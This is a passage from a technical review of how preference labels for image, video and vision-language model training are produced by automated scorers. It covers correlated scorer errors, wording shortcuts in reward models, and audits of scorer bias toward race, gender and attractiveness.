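| DPO, ImageReward labels | 20.45 | 0.391 | 6.097 | 0.2645 |

Each set of labels compared best with the other on the scorer closest to it. ImageReward's labels raised the ImageReward score twice as much as the human labels did, but raised PickScore only about a third as much. PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, so it is biased towards their labels, and its result doesn't show that the human labels are better. On HPSv2, which supplied neither set of labels, the two were almost level, with the human labels slightly ahead.

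Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used SDXL to generate 16 new images for each Pick-a-Pic v2 prompt, then paired the images with the highest and lowest PickScore. SDXL trained with DPO on these pairs scored about the same on PickScore as a version trained on the human pairs (22.74 against 22.71), and the same on MPS. It scored lower on VQAScore (0.825 against 0.834), so the human data may be better for teaching a model to follow prompts. Because the images changed along with the labels, this comparison doesn't show which labels were better.

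### Why five scorers can amount to one

If five scorers each get 70% of pairs right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, because a wrong label needs at least three scorers to make the same mistake. If three of the scorers always agree, those three decide every vote and accuracy drops to 70%.

Syn-Pic's scorers fall between these extremes. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS are built on CLIP, and VQAScore uses a CLIP image encoder. If CLIP misses a detail in a picture, four of the five scores may not reflect it. The three scorers built directly on CLIP can also lose the end of a long prompt in the same way. Adding another CLIP-based scorer would make the vote look more decisive without correcting either error.

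Scorers can also favour the same qualities because they were trained on similar human choices. Lee and colleagues trained SDXL with DPO on labels from MPS, which is meant to capture overall preference, and used three scorers to compare the trained model's images with the original's. The trained model won 58.5% of the comparisons by MPS and 61.7% by VILA, which rates attractiveness without considering the prompt. It won only 49.3% by VQAScore, which checks the image against the prompt. The MPS labels had mainly improved how the images looked. Several scorers that favour appearance would outvote one that checks the prompt, as in the apple example.

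ImageReward and CLIP often disagree in the SynthAlign experiments, but that doesn't show that their errors are independent. Two scorers can differ on style for most prompts and still both be wrong about the number of apples in an image.

### Combining scorers that measure different things

CaPO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for matching the prompt and VILA for attractiveness. It puts them on a common scale by estimating how often an image would beat the model's other images for the same prompt:

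average win probability = the mean of sigmoid(this image's score − another image's score) over the other images

Under Syn-Pic's count, any lead is worth one full win. Here a lead of 0.1 is worth 0.52 and a lead of 3 is worth 0.95, so near-ties have little influence. (Lee and colleagues use a slightly different formula for VQAScore.)

CaPO then chooses pairs without adding the three numbers together. Suppose three images have these average win probabilities:

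| Image | MPS | VQAScore | VILA | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Adding the scores would make R the winner, although it matches the prompt worst. CaPO instead selects the images that no other image equals or beats on all three scorers (P and R), and the images that don't beat any other on all three (Q and R). R is in both groups, so it can't be a winner. That leaves P, which beats Q on every scorer.

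When training SDXL with DPO, this rule worked better than summing. Measured by VILA, the model trained with this rule won 78.6% of comparisons against the original model, versus 71.9% with summing. Its average VQAScore was 0.834, versus 0.829 with summing and 0.826 for the original model.

CaPO also changes the loss. It trains the policy until the gap between winner and loser in its own implicit reward matches the gap in average win probability. DPO has no such target, so it keeps rewarding a larger gap. When VILA alone supplied the labels, SDXL trained with DPO won 46.4% of comparisons by VQAScore, so it had become worse at following prompts. With CaPO's loss it won 49.6%, and it also did slightly better on VILA. A target for each pair seems to limit the damage from a one-sided scorer, but it can't add information that the scorer lacks.

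### Labelling video pairs: VideoDPO

Video gives scorers another way to disagree, because a clip can look good in every frame and still have poor motion. *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) labels video pairs with a combined score called OmniScore. It rates single frames for image quality and attractiveness. Across frames, it measures subject and background consistency, flicker, and the smoothness and amount of motion. A vision-language model rates how well the video matches the prompt.

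They took 10,000 prompts written by people and had the policy generate four videos for each. The video with the highest OmniScore became the winner and the one with the lowest became the loser. They then gave more weight to pairs with unusual scores:

weight = ( c / √( p(winner) × p(loser) ) )^α

Here c is a constant and p is the share of all generated videos whose scores fall in the same narrow band. If one pair's scores both lie in bands that each hold 1% of videos, and another pair's both lie in bands that each hold 4%, the first pair counts four times as much when α = 1. Very high and very low scores are rare, so this weighting usually favours pairs with a wide gap between their scores.

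The main test was VBench, a benchmark that rates video on 16 dimensions. For VideoCrafter2, one of three policies, the total score rose from 80.44 to 81.93. Most of the improvement was in following prompts. The score for showing several requested objects rose from 40.7 to 52.3, and the score for their positions rose from 35.9 to 48.7. But the score for amount of motion fell from 42.5 to 32.6, and motion smoothness fell from 97.7 to 92.2. OmniScore measures both, but a good result on another measure can outweigh a poor result on these in the combined score. The other two policies, T2V-Turbo and CogVideo, gained less overall, and their videos moved slightly more than before.

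Labelling by a single quality lowered VideoCrafter2's total score below its level before training, to 80.20 when the labels were based only on the match to the prompt and to 79.65 when they were based only on attractiveness. Fine-tuning on the winning videos alone lowered it further, to 78.78. Fine-tuning on winners had helped in Syn-Pic, perhaps because many of the winning images came from models better than SDXL. VideoCrafter2's winners were its own videos, so learning to avoid the losers may have mattered more.

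Liu and colleagues also tested filtering. Removing the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps lowered the total from 81.93 to 81.42, and removing three-quarters lowered it to 80.08. They suggest that losing those prompts hurt the policy. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that deleting pairs was worse than reweighting them, although they deleted the easy pairs.

The results for the weighting formula are less certain. The reported total is 80.89 without it and 81.51 with α = 0.5. But the table comparing numbers of videos per prompt lists identical VBench figures for two and three videos, while the PickScore figures differ. One set is probably a copying error, so the reported benefit of either weighting or generating more videos may be wrong.

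A newer scorer, VideoReward, addresses another weakness of combined scores. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu and colleagues point out that a scorer can give the same video different visual quality scores when the prompt changes. VideoReward places its markers for visual quality and motion before the prompt in the input, so those two scores can depend only on the video, and places the marker for matching the prompt after it. Its training data contains 182,000 comparisons of videos by 12 models, including newer ones such as Kling 1.5.

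### Judging a model with the scorers that labelled its data

If a scorer labels the training pairs and then rates the trained model, a higher rating may only show that the model has learned what the scorer rewards. Much of the evidence above has this problem to some degree. Lee and colleagues measured CaPO mainly with the scorers that had chosen its pairs, although SDXL's GenEval score also rose, from 0.55 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues modelled OmniScore on VBench. None of the three *VideoDPO* policies changed by more than 0.03 on PickScore.

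Circularity is less of a concern for Syn-Pic. VQAScore helped label the pairs and also rated the trained model, but the models behind DSG and Q-Align took no part in the labelling. Even the VQAScore results seem little affected. Training on HPSv2.1's labels alone gave a VQAScore of 86.22, and adding VQAScore and three other scorers to the vote raised it only to 86.27.

Evaluating with more scorers doesn't necessarily help, since they can share errors just as the labelling scorers can. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates on PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and an aesthetic score, most of which build on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic v2 beat the original model in 77% of comparisons on average. Kang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on 5,000 pairs labelled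 by people. Training had improved its denoising more for the winner than for the loser in only 51% of pairs, about chance. The images may still be better, but the high win rate doesn't show that the model had learned to distinguish the images people preferred from the ones they rejected.

Human ratings are the most direct check, and even a small set helps. In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) trained fast image generators on Pick-a-Pic v2's human labels and evaluated them with PickScore, which was trained on the same users' preferences. They also had people rate images for 80 prompts. The unaligned SDXL-Turbo averaged 3.68 for matching the prompt and 3.15 for attractiveness, and the version trained with their method averaged 4.20 and 3.86. A rival method, DrPO, which had raised PickScore less, averaged 3.70 and 3.16, almost the same as the unaligned model.

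## When scores reward the wording and not what the image shows

A scorer for answers about images can often predict the preferred answer from the text alone, whereas a scorer for generated images has to process the picture, because the picture is the response. SynthAlign's scorer, ArmoRM, receives only text. But reward models that also receive the image can still learn to predict the label from the wording alone.

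### How little the image adds

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in three datasets. GPT-4V graded the responses in VLFeedback. The losing responses in POVID are corrupted copies of good answers, and the winning responses in RLHF-V are human corrections of a model's answers. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, starting each time from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B, and tested each one on held-out pairs from all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ordered correctly.

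| Training data | Test on VLFeedback | Test on POVID | Test on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models' accuracy averaged 91.4% when the test pairs came from the training dataset and 68.1% when they came from another. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V, although both datasets are meant to reduce hallucination. The amount of data explains little of this gap. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

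Li and colleagues then tested reward models without images. Models that were also trained without images lost only 1.2 points on matching data, while those trained with images lost 2.8. On POVID, the model trained and tested without images still got 99.5% of pairs right. Nobody can tell from text alone whether a cup in a photograph is red or blue, so POVID's wording must contain other clues about which response was rejected. The text-only models did much worse on the other datasets, where those clues no longer worked.

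A developer who labels a policy's own answers is usually working with unfamiliar data too, so the 68.1% is a better guide to label quality than the 91.4%. But neither figure predicts the label error rate for a particular policy.

### Measuring reliance on wording

Low accuracy on unfamiliar data could have many causes. To isolate the effect of wording, Li and colleagues train two reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs, one with the images and one without. They then take a different dataset and divide its pairs into those that the text-only model orders correctly and those that it gets wrong. Their measure, which they call shortcut-failure degradation, compares how well the model with images does on the two groups:

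reliance on shortcuts = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 pairs right. The model with images gets 51 of those 60 right (85%) but only 18 of the other 40 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, and its reliance on shortcuts is the gap between 85% and 45%, or 40 points. A model that copied the text-only model's choices would have a gap of 100 points, and one whose mistakes were unrelated to those choices would have a gap of about zero.

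In the six combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data, the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The measure probably overstates reliance somewhat, because some pairs are difficult for any model and some are mislabelled. Both models would miss more of these pairs even if one used the image well. That might account for much of a 14-point gap, but it is less likely to explain a 57-point gap.

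### What gives the loser away

Length is the easiest clue to check. The winner is the longer response in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A scorer that learned from POVID to give short answers higher scores would do badly on RLHF-V, which may partly explain the 47.8% in the table. The text-only models also use other clues, since they lost only a little accuracy when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that winners and losers were equally likely to be longer.

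Li and colleagues found a subtler clue in POVID. Inserting an error into a good answer often adds description that is irrelevant to the question, and reward models learn to treat such description as a sign of the rejected answer. Suppose the question asks what colour an umbrella is, the preferred answer is "The umbrella is red", and the rejected answer is "The umbrella is blue, and a small dog is sitting under it." A scorer can rank this pair correctly just by penalising the mention of a dog. If the true answer were the one that mentioned a dog, the same scorer would choose the false one. When Li and colleagues slightly changed both answers in a real POVID pair, neither the model with images nor the text-only model scored the correct answer higher.

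Reward models may learn clues in the wording first because they are easier to learn than the details of an image. Li and colleagues divided each image into more pieces to give the model finer detail. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from 6 pieces to 12 hardly reduced their reliance on wording. Larger models were more accurate overall, but models of every size tested did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

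### When wording is a fair guide to quality

One could object, as in SynthAlign's case, that well-worded answers are often accurate, so a scorer that relies on wording would still get most labels right.

A policy is asked what the market stall in a photograph sells. One answer is "It sells oranges, stacked in wooden crates behind a price sign," and the other is "It sells fruit." If the crates hold oranges, the first answer is better, and a scorer that relies on wording and favours detail labels the pair correctly. If they hold lemons, the second answer is better, but the scorer gives the same label because the text hasn't changed. Favouring detail works only as often as the policy's details are true. It is therefore least reliable for a policy that hallucinates often, which is the kind a developer most wants to correct.

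Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measured how often this kind of shortcut fails for judge models. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant and detailed. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human preferences, people chose the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. Always picking the more informative answer would therefore be right 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o was when it judged with the image (66.5%).

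GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the others. Its errors therefore fell mostly on pairs where the better answer says less. Removing the image lowered its overall accuracy by just one point. Training a policy on such labels would repeatedly reward it for adding detail, whether or not the detail is true.

Controlling for length removes only part of the problem. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracies fell from 59.0 points to 44.6. GPT-4o could often answer the question correctly itself and still chose the wrong answer as a judge. Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference answer, and compare the originals with it. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%. Its accuracy on pairs with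 a less informative winner rose to 45.3%, which is still below chance. In a test with another judge model, the extra step roughly doubled the time per pair.

Persuasive text can mislead a judge even when the answer stays the same. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that adding an ordinary, plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

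Judge models differ greatly in how much they use the image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 judge models grade responses from 1 to 10, then grade the same responses with an unrelated image in place of the right one. They measured the drop in grade as a share of the largest drop possible, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 50% because the lowest grade is 1. The average was about 96% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 30% for GPT-5.1 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. A judge with a percentage as low as GPT-4.1 mini's would give many answers a good grade whatever the picture showed.

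### Giving more weight to pairs where wording misleads

Li and colleagues' remedy for trained reward models doesn't require new data. During training, a text-only model learns from the same pairs alongside the main one. Both models compute the usual reward-model loss on each pair, and the two losses determine how much the pair counts:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main model's loss)

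The main model then trains on its own loss multiplied by this weight. Suppose it scores the winner 1 point above the loser, for a loss of 0.31. If the text-only model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.29. If the text-only model scores the winner 2 points below the loser, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.87. The pair with misleading wording therefore counts three times as much as the pair that the text-only model ranks correctly.

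Any pair on which the two models have the same loss gets a weight of 0.5. This offers some protection against bad labels. If a label is wrong, both models may fail to predict it, and the pair then gets a middling weight. A simpler rule that favoured every pair the text-only model got wrong would give such pairs high weights.

After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so scoring takes no more computation than before. With this method, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on matching data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Reward models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less on unfamiliar data, at 6.4 and 6.8 points.

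Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, which is close to how a labelling pipeline chooses a winner. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Picking answers with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered the score to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. On LLaVA-Bench, a chat benchmark, the ordinary POVID reward model lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6, while the reweighted version raised it to 73.8. The reweighted version did better in all nine comparisons, although some gains were small. These results are less certain than the accuracy figures because GPT-4o graded all the answers, and it also tends to favour informative ones.

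### Making the two answers look alike

Another approach is to remove the clues from the pairs. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) starts with a correct answer from an existing dataset and has GPT-4o change only the part that matters, so "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image." GPT-4o works from the text and is told what kind of error to make, such as a wrong count or position. For some categories, such as colours and counts, it also gets a list of overused substitutions to avoid, so that no particular wrong value becomes a clue. In a human check of 500 of the 30,000 pairs, 97% met the requirements.

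The table compares VaPR with three other datasets. Edit distance is the average number of word changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the length gap is in tokens. The last three columns show LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores after training on each dataset. CV-Bench covers counting and spatial relations, and NaturalBench uses paired images and questions to detect models that ignore the image.

| Training data | Edit distance | Length gap | CV-Bench | NaturalBench | POPE |
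|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62.1 | 12.7 | 85.9 |
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 62.9 | 14.5 | 85.4 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | 62.3 | 13.1 | 86.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 59.8 | 12.9 | 78.9 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 61.1 | 13.4 | 86.2 |

VaPR gave the best results on CV-Bench and NaturalBench, but the differences are small. Its largest gain in points was on the chat benchmark LLaVA-in-the-Wild, from 64.8 to 76.2. Across ten benchmarks, the average relative gain was 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers alone made LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly worse, so the benefit came from the contrast between winning and losing answers.

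Training progress also suggests that VaPR's pairs are harder to separate by style. With POVID, the policy soon learned to favour the winner in nearly every pair, while with VaPR it improved gradually. Wadhawan and colleagues take the rapid progress on POVID as a sign that the policy was learning from length and style. But the datasets also contain different questions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of VaPR's advantage comes from matching the answers.

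Zhang and colleagues share the Seed team's concern that a reward model can learn to recognise inserted errors. VaPR makes this harder by keeping the edits small, but GPT-4o still edited every rejected response and left most of the preferred ones alone. A low edit distance doesn't rule out a pattern in the words GPT-4o substitutes. Training a text-only model on VaPR's pairs would test for such a pattern more directly.

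Developers have also tried to correct length bias in the scorer, sometimes too strongly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five text-only reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one 49.5% of the time, and padding the correct answer raised this to 83.7%. For a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, padding lowered the rate from 81.2% to 56.2%. All four newer models penalised padding to some degree, so a developer can't assume that a scorer's length bias favours long answers.

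Fein and colleagues reduce length bias without retraining the reward model. They average the model's internal activations separately for padded and concise answers, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. Removing the component along that direction from each new activation raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged.

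### When the candidates come from several models

Style becomes a stronger clue when winners and losers tend to come from different models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work this out for text datasets in which one model writes every winner and another writes every loser. For a stylistic feature such as bullet points, a classifier that checks only for that feature can identify the winner with

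accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |share of winners with the feature − share of losers with the feature|

If 80% of the winning model's answers use bullet points and 30% of the losing model's do, the classifier is right 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the difference between the models stays the same. If the winning model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the differences may cancel in the overall average and make the dataset look balanced, but a policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

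Curci and colleagues then trained OLMo2-1B, a small language model, on two versions of a dataset. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points when the answers came from many models and a judge ranked them. The score fell by 0.14 points, averaged over several model pairs, when all the answers came from a fixed pair and the larger model's answer always won. Using more models recovered part of the loss for most of the policies they tested, even without a judge. But if the stronger models in a pool share a style, adding models doesn't remove that clue to which answer won.

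The VLFeedback experiment described earlier is a multimodal example, since always labelling GPT-4V's answer the winner made the policy worse at visual perception.

A scorer can create the same imbalance if it favours one model's style. Fein and colleagues tested this on 4,800 text responses generated by 24 models. They used ten language models to measure how typical each response was of one model compared with the others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the same family, tended to score slightly lower.

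These correlations don't hold quality constant, so text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may score well partly because it is better. Fein and colleagues also found that style was harder to remove than length, because no single direction in the activations captured it. Their results cover text-only scorers, the kind SynthAlign uses to score answers from several models. If such a scorer favours one model's style, that model's answers will win more often than their quality warrants, and the policy can learn to imitate that style.

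Zhang and colleagues designed the training data for their scorer, DT2IT-MRM, to avoid this. For each prompt, one model chosen at random from a pool of six writes all the candidates. If all are good, the same model answers again from a degraded version of the image, which produces a worse answer in the same style. If all are bad, a randomly chosen proprietary model writes a better one with the help of a reference answer. In that last case the winner and loser again come from different sources, though varying the model should make the source a weaker clue to which answer won.

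Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on their pairs with others trained on equal amounts of existing data. Over three benchmarks combined, their pairs gave 77.5% accuracy against 71.2% for *MM-RLHF*, whose preferred responses often come from the stronger models in a fixed set. Their pairs gave 78.9% against 72.7% for VLFeedback, and 78.5% against 73.2% for RLAIF-V. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and labelling methods, and the researchers' separate tests of the later pipeline steps don't isolate the effect of using one model per prompt.

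Labelling DPO pairs with DT2IT-MRM raised the policy's score on MMHal-Bench from 2.93 to 3.18. Labels from IXC-2.5-Reward raised it to 3.11, and labels from Skywork-VL Reward raised it to 3.04. These differences are much smaller than those on LLaVA-Wilder, the chat benchmark used for the DPO scores given earlier.

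## When image scores favour certain people and styles

Scorers for generated images can give higher scores for traits unrelated to the prompt or the picture's quality, such as the apparent race of the person shown. Kirstain and colleagues warned that the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users might contain biases. In 2026, two audits measured what PickScore and similar scorers favour.

Both audits include experiments that optimize images or image generators directly against a score. These show what the score favours, but not what happens to a model trained on pairs labelled with that score.

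### Matched images that differ in race or gender

For the first audit, published in April, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, compared scores for images that were alike except for the apparent race or gender of the person. The images came from three existing datasets, one of faces and two of people in various jobs and settings. Each scorer rated them against prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" or a description of a dishonest person. The researchers then fitted

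score = b0 + b1 × race + b2 × gender + b3 × (race × gender) + error

where b1 and b3 each stand for several coefficients, because race has several categories. If a scorer responded only to quality and the match to the prompt, b1, b2 and b3 would all be close to zero. Many were not. Matching the images makes it unlikely that composition or sharpness caused the differences, although the matches are imperfect and sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

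HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even when the prompt described someone as dishonest, so an association between White people and good qualities can't explain the ranking. VQAScore ranked images of White people highest for flattering prompts but below images of Black people for unflattering ones, which looks more like a stereotype.

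Gender made the most difference for occupations. Scorers tended to rate male faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. They also rated male faces higher for many majority-female jobs, but didn't rate female faces higher for majority-male jobs. The differences were smaller in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces. A picture of a male nurse matches the prompt "a photo of a nurse" just as well as a picture of a female one, so a label that depends on gender is a systematic error, even if the scorers have only learned who does which job.

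The order of the groups was more consistent than the size of the gaps between them. The order matters most for labelling, because DPO does not use the margin. A small but consistent gap can decide every pair whose candidates are otherwise equally good, but it makes no difference when one is clearly better.

### Optimizing images for a score

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when an image is changed to raise its score. They used ReNO, a method for generators that turn random noise into an image in one step. ReNO adjusts the noise to raise the image's score, here over 100 optimisation steps, without changing the generator.

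One set of prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or woman doing something ordinary, such as riding a bike. A classifier checked each picture for sexual content before and after optimization. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Because such classifiers may flag women's bodies more readily, the researchers also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, which rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects. They also optimized pictures for a simple measure of fine detail that involves no training data, to see what optimization does by itself. PickScore produced the largest increases of all the scores tested.

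Another experiment tested whether optimization changes the apparent race or gender of the person pictured. The prompts named one of 15 occupations and gave no race or gender. For each occupation, the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce a person of a particular race and gender, such as an Asian female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then optimized the noise for each score and classified the person again. With HPSv2, 89.2% of the pictures first classified as non-White were classified as White after optimization. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. For pictures of Black people, it was over 80% with both HPSv2 and ImageReward. Pictures first classified as White almost always kept that classification.

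Another possible explanation is that disturbing carefully chosen noise returns the image generator to its default, which is often to show White people. To test this, the researchers ran the optimization to lower the score instead of raising it. Most non-White subjects then kept their classification, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward more pictures became classified as Black. The direction of the change therefore depends on the score.

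A weakness is that the race classifier uses CLIP and HPSv2 is built on CLIP, so optimizing for HPSv2 might change the classification by altering lighting or style. But ImageReward isn't built on CLIP, and optimizing for it had nearly as strong an effect.

The percentages don't measure how strongly a scorer prefers White people, because optimization can turn a small preference into a large effect. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that maximizing the average score without any restraint leads to a single image, the one with the highest score. If the generator produces a lower-scoring image, shifting that probability to the best image raises the average. When they trained SDXL directly on PickScore, its pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn lost their variety in pose and background. Some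 loss of variety would therefore occur even with a fair score.

Labelled pairs limit the effect, because the winner has to be one of the candidates. If four pictures of a doctor all show White men, race can't affect the label. If one shows a Black woman and the scorer consistently ranks such pictures slightly lower, that picture will lose more often than it should. The closest to direct evidence is in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which reports that a model trained on Pick-a-Pic pairs, with labels softened by a reward model, sometimes produced overly feminized people from neutral prompts. The paper attributes this to stereotypes in the dataset, so the reward model may have little to do with it. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examines how such bias reaches a video model.

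### Attractive faces

The second audit concerns facial attractiveness, which annotators may not realize they are judging. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Some ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. They then rated each face's attractiveness.

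Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws introduced by an image generator can't explain this result. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings could have influenced their ratings.

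Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard from these rankings. They matched attractive generated faces, with an average rating of 68 out of 100, against real photographs with an average of 34. The generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In the opposite match-up, the real faces were rated about 10 points more attractive and led by only 12 Elo points. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, and the results don't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

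The researchers tested whether scorers had learned the same preference by using an editing model to change 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, one at a time in 100 photographs of faces. They made each edit at four strengths, which gave 16,000 images. Attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did for four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth among the attributes for ImageReward, with a correlation of 0.30.

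The researchers included CLIP as a control because several of these scorers started from it. Attractiveness wasn't among CLIP's five strongest correlates, which suggests that the bias came from training on human preferences. Changing the captions didn't remove the correlation with attractiveness, except in ImageReward, where detailed captions eliminated it.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it look younger or improve the picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which were also part of its training data. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness in two separate datasets. This correlation is weaker than in the edited images, but editing can't have caused it.

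They also optimized images for HPSv2.1 with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model rated the results for attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even as the images moved away from the prompt, with the average attractiveness rating rising from 0.15 to 0.87.

In a smaller test of 300 images, optimization changed 61 faces from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger. But in the first audit, ImageReward changed more than 39% of female subjects to male. The two audits used different scorers and prompts, with faces in one and occupations in the other, so they don't show that image scorers always favour one gender.

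### What annotators are asked to judge

ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces may come from its annotators' instructions. Pick-a-Pic asked users to click the image they personally preferred, and the instructions for the HPS data mentioned personal aesthetic appeal alongside image quality. In *ImageReward* (2023), annotators judged how well an image matched the prompt, its fidelity, and whether it was harmless. They rated each image and marked its problems before ranking the set, which may also have drawn their attention to flaws.

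The 47-person study supports this explanation, because it varied the wording while keeping the task the same. Attractiveness influenced people who ranked by aesthetic preference more than those who ranked by fidelity (p = 0.028). The fidelity wording reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. ImageReward's definition of fidelity also included whether objects were "aesthetically pleasing", so its annotators weren't judging technical quality alone.

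Instructions that reduce one bias may have no effect on another. ImageReward's annotators were told to treat biased content as harmful, yet ImageReward was one of the two scorers that most consistently ranked White people highest. An annotator who sees one picture of a White doctor has no reason to mark it as biased, because the pattern appears only over many choices.

*Z-Reward* (2026) describes a more detailed procedure. Annotators rate each image separately for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, then compare images for the same prompt that received similar ratings and adjust the ratings by half a point. Separate ratings let a developer give aesthetics less weight, but they may not remove the preference for attractive faces, since people in the 47-person study showed it even when judging fidelity.

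### Correcting a score for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the scorer unchanged:

adjusted score = S + b0 × A + b1

Here S is the original score and A is the face's predicted attractiveness. They choose b0 and b1 to minimize

squared change in the scores + λ × mutual information between A and the adjusted score

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and is zero when the two are independent. The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals, and λ sets the weight given to independence.

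Suppose b0 is −2 and b1 is 1. One image scores 10.0 and has an attractiveness of 0.9, so its adjusted score is 10.0 − 1.8 + 1 = 9.2. Another scores 9.5 and has an attractiveness of 0.4, so its adjusted score is 9.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 9.7. The second image now has the higher score. Because b1 is the same for both images, only b0 can change a label.

The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 more from each. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across four scorers and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. Even at the highest original correlation, attractiveness accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores, so many pairs would probably keep their labels.

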